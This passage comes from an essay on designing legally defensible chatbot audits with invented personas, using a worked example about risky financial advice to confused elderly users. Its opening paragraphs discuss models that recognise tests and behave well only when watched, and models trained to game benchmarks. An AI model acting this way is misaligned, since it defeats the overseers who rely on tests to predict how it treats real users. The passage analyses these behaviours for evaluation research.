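The model may treat accounts differently even if the operator treats them all the same way. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness as one reason that testing only a finished model is not enough. In a hypothetical study, a model's written reasoning mentions the possibility of a test in 90% of conversations.

That figure would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict ordinary behavior from tests, but it would not mean that the model could identify tests with 90% accuracy. To establish that, researchers would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work, because a model that suspects everyone would score highly without being able to tell tests from real work. The figure also would not show how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, however,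 even many successful tests are weak evidence of how it treats customers.

Training could make this worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. A team can reduce this risk by using new questions written the way real users write.

The company's permission does not by itself cause evaluation awareness, because the model receives only the conversation and whatever the operator adds to it. A special research account could still reveal the test if the operator adds instructions that mention the study. Questions that read like an exam can also reveal it, even if the study is hidden from the operator. A believable persona can reduce this second problem, and permission to use false identities reduces the legal risk of creating one.

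### Permission without a warning

A team can ask for general permission and keep the details to itself. Suppose OpenAI agrees in January that a university may open up to 60 accounts with invented ages during the year, at the normal price and without affecting other users. Before sending the first prompt, the team gives a sealed list of the accounts to a lawyer or another trusted party. OpenAI receives the list after the team finishes collecting data. Because OpenAI would not know which accounts to favor, it could improve the results only by improving the product for many real teenagers as well.

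The agreement should also stop the operator from trying to identify the accounts. When companies hire security testers, a few executives authorize a simulated break-in without telling the employees who defend the network, so that those employees respond realistically. An AI company could similarly limit knowledge of the study to its legal department. The researchers would have to trust the lawyers not to tell the product team, so the timing should stay secret from everyone at the company.

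A university or nonprofit could also approve the studies, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, but without issuing identifiable research keys. The organization would check each protocol, tell the operator how many accounts to expect over the year, and resolve disputes over whether a suspended account belonged to an approved study. Researchers would get independent review and keep their personas. Operators would have to let researchers they could not identify deceive them, and many may refuse.

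A team can also measure whether permission changed the result. It would disclose half of its accounts to the operator, keep the other half secret and send the same messages from both groups. If dangerous answers occurred in 5% of conversations on the disclosed accounts and 15% on the secret ones, about 140 independent conversations in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Similar rates would suggest that the team could use the disclosed accounts for the rest of the work. The comparison would be legally safest if the operator had agreed to it in advance without knowing which accounts were secret.

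Asking for permission carries a legal risk, because a team that goes ahead after a refusal is worse off than one that never asked. The refusal would make it harder to argue that the operator did not care about false identities, and that argument is an important part of a defense to wire fraud. If the operator also clearly bars the team from its service, the team could be in much the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter.

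## Designing a study that can be defended

Suppose a university team wants to know whether four popular chatbots give riskier financial advice to users who seem old and confused. The team writes 50 questions about money, asks each one as three different personas, and repeats every combination five times on each chatbot, for a total of 4 × 3 × 50 × 5 = 3,000 conversations. This example illustrates general principles and is not legal advice. A real team would need a lawyer who knew its circumstances.

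### Personas and the measure of risk

The three personas ask about the same financial problems:

- a 45-year-old who writes clearly;
- a 78-year-old who writes clearly;
- a 78-year-old who repeats questions, mixes up two accounts and loses track of what an adviser said.

The team can measure the effect of age by comparing the two clear writers and the effect of confusion by comparing the two 78-year-olds, but without a confused 45-year-old it cannot tell whether confusion matters more in old age. It also has to put the same financial facts into all three versions of a question, or a chatbot might give the confused persona worse advice because it had less information. People who work with older clients should check the wording, since an unrealistic persona would weaken this study as much as it would weaken a test with an invented teenager.

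The team could draw topics from *GrandGuard* (2026), which sorts the dangers chatbots pose to older people into 50 detailed types. It found that earlier research on this group had focused mostly on chatbots' usefulness rather than their safety.

The closest real study is *Safe for Whom?* (2025), by Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues. They collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had another AI model score each answer's safety from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable users, answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the scoring model knew nothing about the user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the user's profile. Adding up to five personal facts to the question did not close the gap.

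If raters in the invented study know who is asking, they may score identical advice as riskier for the confused persona, and the team could mistake their concern for a difference between the chatbots' answers. The team should therefore score every answer once without the persona, to see whether a chatbot treats users differently, and once with it, to see whether the advice suits the user. A chatbot that gives everyone the same advice would pass the first test but could still fail the second. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check their AI scores against human ratings, so the team would also have financial advisers score 300 randomly chosen answers.

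As with the Center's 1,200 API responses, precision depends mainly on the number of different questions, and here there are only 50. If the gap between two personas on one chatbot varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points, and the margin of error is about 7 points. Using 100 questions would narrow that margin more than asking the same 50 ten times each.

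### The main study through the API

The team runs the 3,000 conversations through the companies' APIs, using its own name and payment card, and uses the persona only in the messages. Each company then knows who its customer is and charges by the amount of text, regardless of the age given in the messages. The claim to be 78 is still false, but it is hard to see what money or property the company would give up because of it, so a fraud case would be very weak.

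The contract risk remains. According to Park and Albert, courts usually enforce developer and API agreements, but are less likely to enforce the take-it-or-leave-it terms of consumer websites. An API agreement may also restrict what researchers can publish. They suggest asking whether each contract binds the researcher, whether the planned work would break a specific term, and what could happen if it did. The team should answer these questions for each company before the study starts.

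Using the API also makes the results less realistic. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the APIs and apps of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Wang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the apps' behavior by adding publicly circulated versions of their hidden instructions or by changing other settings. The tests included general knowledge, social bias and flattery, so the gap for financial advice to a confused person could be larger, smaller or reversed.

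Another cautious option is to build a copy of the chatbot from the same underlying model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) gives the example of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that uses a calculator for arithmetic. A copy would lack the calculator, so a tester would have to disregard its arithmetic errors. A copy of a financial chatbot might lack a fraud warning that the real one gives, which would be a serious problem for this study.

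### A smaller comparison in the apps

The team repeats part of the study in the consumer apps to estimate what testing through the API misses. Three team members register on all four apps under their real names and birth dates. They choose 20 of the 50 questions at random and ask each one twice per persona on each app, for 480 conversations. They enter each persona in the settings where users can describe themselves, and clear it before entering the next.

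The persona is now in the account details as well as the messages. But each company had the person's true name and age when it opened the account, so the false profile was not why it opened the account. A company whose terms prohibit misleading information anywhere in the service could still claim a breach. The team types everything by hand to avoid breaking a ban on automated access. At four minutes per conversation, the typing would take about 32 hours.

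The team rotates the personas among the accounts so that one account's peculiarities do not look like an effect of age. It also runs both parts of the study over the same days, because companies often change their models without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that even a model identified by name can keep changing.

Suppose that on those 20 questions, the confused persona gets risky advice in 18% of API conversations and the 45-year-old in 10%. In the apps, the figures are 25% and 12%. The gap is eight points through the API and 13 points in the apps, so the best estimate is that API testing understates the gap by five points. The margin of error on that estimate is about ten points, even if every conversation is treated as independent. The team could fairly say that the gap in the apps probably isn't 20 points larger than the gap through the API, but it could not show that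 the gap in the apps is larger at all. Halving the margin would take about four times as many conversations in both parts.

Registering invented people would probably add little. ChatGPT gives users a different product if their birth date makes them 14, but there is no obvious reason it would do so if they were 78. The main benefit would be to rule out special treatment of known researchers, which the team could test by repeating the 480 conversations on 12 invented accounts and comparing the results with those from its own accounts.

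That extra test would probably break the apps' terms, and a company could argue that the team obtained the accounts by lying. Xiao and colleagues explain that a lawyer may advise a client to break a contract if the likely benefits outweigh the consequences, but may not advise conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The team should leave out the invented accounts unless it has a specific reason to suspect special treatment.

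### Other precautions and their costs

| Choice | Legal element | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the normal price, and don't open extra accounts to get around a free plan's limits | Intent to defraud and loss of money or property; since Kousisis, paying in full is only a partial defense | Paid plans may use better models than the free plans many people have, so the team should use the free plan where one exists |
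| If a persona needs a name, check that the name and contact details match no real person | Identity theft; harm to bystanders | A name can suggest ethnicity or class as well as age, so all three personas should share one or have none |
| Provide no identity documents for a persona, and stop using an account that requires them | False-document laws | The team loses data and cannot study what happens after an identity check |
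| Turn off features that send messages or make trades | Privacy law; fraud against a third party | The team cannot see whether a chatbot would move a confused person's money |
| Don't request hidden instructions or pose as a client to company staff | Confidential information as property; trade secrets | The team can show that advice differs but not why |

The team could recover some of the lost information about trades by building a mock bank. They could give a chatbot permission to use a simulated account and see whether it attempts a transfer, without moving any money. Xiao and colleagues recommend isolated setups like this because researchers who learn only what a system would have done have a good argument that they obtained nothing of value.

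### Blocks and stopping rules

The team should decide before the first conversation what will make it stop:

1. If a system says the team has reached its usage limit, the team waits. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit.
2. If a company blocks an account or internet address, the team stops using all of that company's systems until a lawyer has reviewed the block. Park and Albert say that courts may or may not treat a technical block as withdrawing permission.
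3. If a company sends a cease-and-desist letter, the team also stops and gets advice. The letter is not a court order, but one that mentions "authorization", "permission" or the CFAA deserves particular attention.
4. If a conversation affects a real person, the team stops that test and tells the person what happened.

These rules mainly protect the team's claim that it had authorization, but the team can lose data by following them. To limit the loss, the team should finish each question for all three personas before moving to the next. If a company blocks the study after 30 questions, the team will still have a complete comparison for those 30. The team should also report how many conversations it lost for each persona, because an app that blocks confused users more often could distort the results.

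Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether a stopping rule applies. Otherwise, a critic could reasonably suspect the team of stopping when the results looked most dramatic.

### Records and what they prove

Many of the possible claims depend on what the team intended and knew, and each kind of record would help to prove something different:

- A dated statement of purpose helps rebut a claim of intent to defraud. It should say that the team will publish whether or not it finds a difference.
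- A list of deceptions gives the reason for each one and the less deceptive methods the team considered. It helps show that the team deceived the companies no more than it had to.
- The ethics board's decision shows that a committee considered possible harm to people. The board may decide that the study has no human subjects, in which case the team should get that in writing.
- A preregistration fixes the questions, scoring rules and analysis in advance. It helps answer an accusation that the team selected the worst answers afterward. Publishing it early could alert the companies, so the team should keep it sealed until it has finished collecting data.
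- Complete logs record every message and answer, with the time, account, model name and any error. They can show that the team kept to usage limits, stopped when a company blocked it and took no confidential information.

Legal advice is more complicated as evidence because conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential. A defendant can sometimes rebut a claim of criminal intent by showing that they told a lawyer all the relevant facts and followed the advice in good faith. But this defense usually requires disclosing the advice, including any warnings the team ignored.

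The other side in a lawsuit can generally demand the rest of the records, and good records can hurt the team. The logs list every false statement with the exact time, and they also prove it if the team kept going after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A note that a company "would close this account if it knew" is close to an admission that the truth was material.

Even a sensible precaution can look bad if the team explains it poorly. Wang and colleagues said they limited their pace to respect the companies' limits and to reduce "bot-detection triggers". An opposing lawyer would probably quote only the second reason. The team should record its real scientific reasons and speculate about legal strategy only with its lawyer.

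Destroying awkward records would be worse than keeping them, because courts can penalize someone who destroys evidence after they should have expected a lawsuit. Meta also used missing device data to attack New Mexico's investigation. It is safer to collect only the personal information the study needs and to set a deletion schedule before any dispute begins.

Researchers at public universities have another reason to write carefully. According to Park and Albert, people who dislike a study have used open-records laws to request large amounts of researchers' email. These requests can also cover email that researchers at private universities send to colleagues at public ones.

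### Telling the companies and publishing the results

After collecting the data, the team sends each company its results, the list of accounts and a deadline for pointing out mistakes. Thirty days would be reasonable. This ends the deception and may correct errors, such as a wrong model name. It also gives a company time to threaten the team, or to fix the problem and announce that the study is out of date. A lawyer should therefore read the draft before the team sends anything, and the paper should give the dates of the tests.

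Publishing the study's findings risks defamation claims. Park and Albert think security research findings probably count as a matter of public concern. If the study's do too, a company would have to meet the strict standard that X avoided by not suing for defamation. Giving companies a chance to reply makes it harder to prove that the team recklessly disregarded the truth, as long as the team takes their corrections seriously.

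If its data and scoring rules support the figure, the team can safely report that the confused persona received risky advice in 18% of conversations. It should not write that a company "targets confused pensioners", because the study provides no evidence of the company's motives.

### What researchers say about legal risk

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experienced legal risk. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The study also included eight professionals, among them lawyers, who help researchers in legal trouble. According to *Above the Parapets*, a post on the disclose.io blog, the interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and totaled 54 hours.

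The researchers mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, according to *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026). The CFAA came next, followed by the law on circumvention, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. That order supports the invented study's emphasis on terms of service. Fraud could still be a serious danger, because researchers may not mention a risk they have never heard of. Xiao and colleagues found that many academics do not consider legal risk at all.

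Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found security flaws but kept them secret for fear of legal consequences, and three said someone had offered them "life-changing money" for what they knew. One researcher lost weight after receiving legal threats over work from graduate school, and another spent many months in jail. Threats were disruptive and expensive even when their legal basis was weak and the company never sued.

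Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it. Experiences with university lawyers varied widely and were more often bad than good, partly because those lawyers represent the university. One lawyer said that just appearing on a client's behalf often made a company back down. The invented study's team should therefore pay for a short consultation with an independent lawyer before the study starts. It should also tell the university about the study early, since administrators who first hear of it from an angry company may be less supportive.

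The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk. They also left out identifying details, which makes individual stories hard to check. A pilot survey by Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, is somewhat more encouraging. Half of the security researchers and journalists who responded had received a legal threat, but most of those who had been threatened in any way did not retract or change their work. The two findings are compatible, because asking people how they responded to threats misses projects they dropped before anyone could threaten them.

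### Unequal risks within one team

Suppose the invented study's team is a tenured professor and a doctoral student on a visa. They send the same messages, but a legal dispute would probably harm the student more. The professor has a secure job and can wait a year for the dispute to end. The student may need the results to graduate, has less money for a lawyer and depends on the professor's support. The student could also lose the visa if convicted of fraud.

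The State Department's visa policy may put a noncitizen at risk even without a conviction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, the policy also covers people who study the technology industry's compliance with regulation. Officials could classify a study of financial advice as compliance research if it tests whether chatbots follow consumer-protection rules. Judge Boasberg has suspended the policy, but noncitizens could be at risk again if the suspension ends.

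Senior academics also face this risk. GBH's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a professor who feared losing an H-1B work visa and so stopped publishing op-eds and decided against public events for a new book on disinformation.

A professor who is a citizen has less to fear from immigration officials but may be a more attractive target for a company. Park and Albert note that a researcher's prominence can make a lawsuit more or less likely.

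The team can divide the work to reduce the student's exposure. The professor could sign the API agreements, use the app accounts and answer any letters, while the student writes the questions and analyzes the answers. This doesn't protect the student completely, because prosecutors can charge people who knowingly help with a crime, and the student's name will still be on the paper. Removing the name would offer some protection but could damage the student's career. The student should decide whether to do this after speaking to an immigration lawyer, and should be able to leave the project without losing the professor's support.
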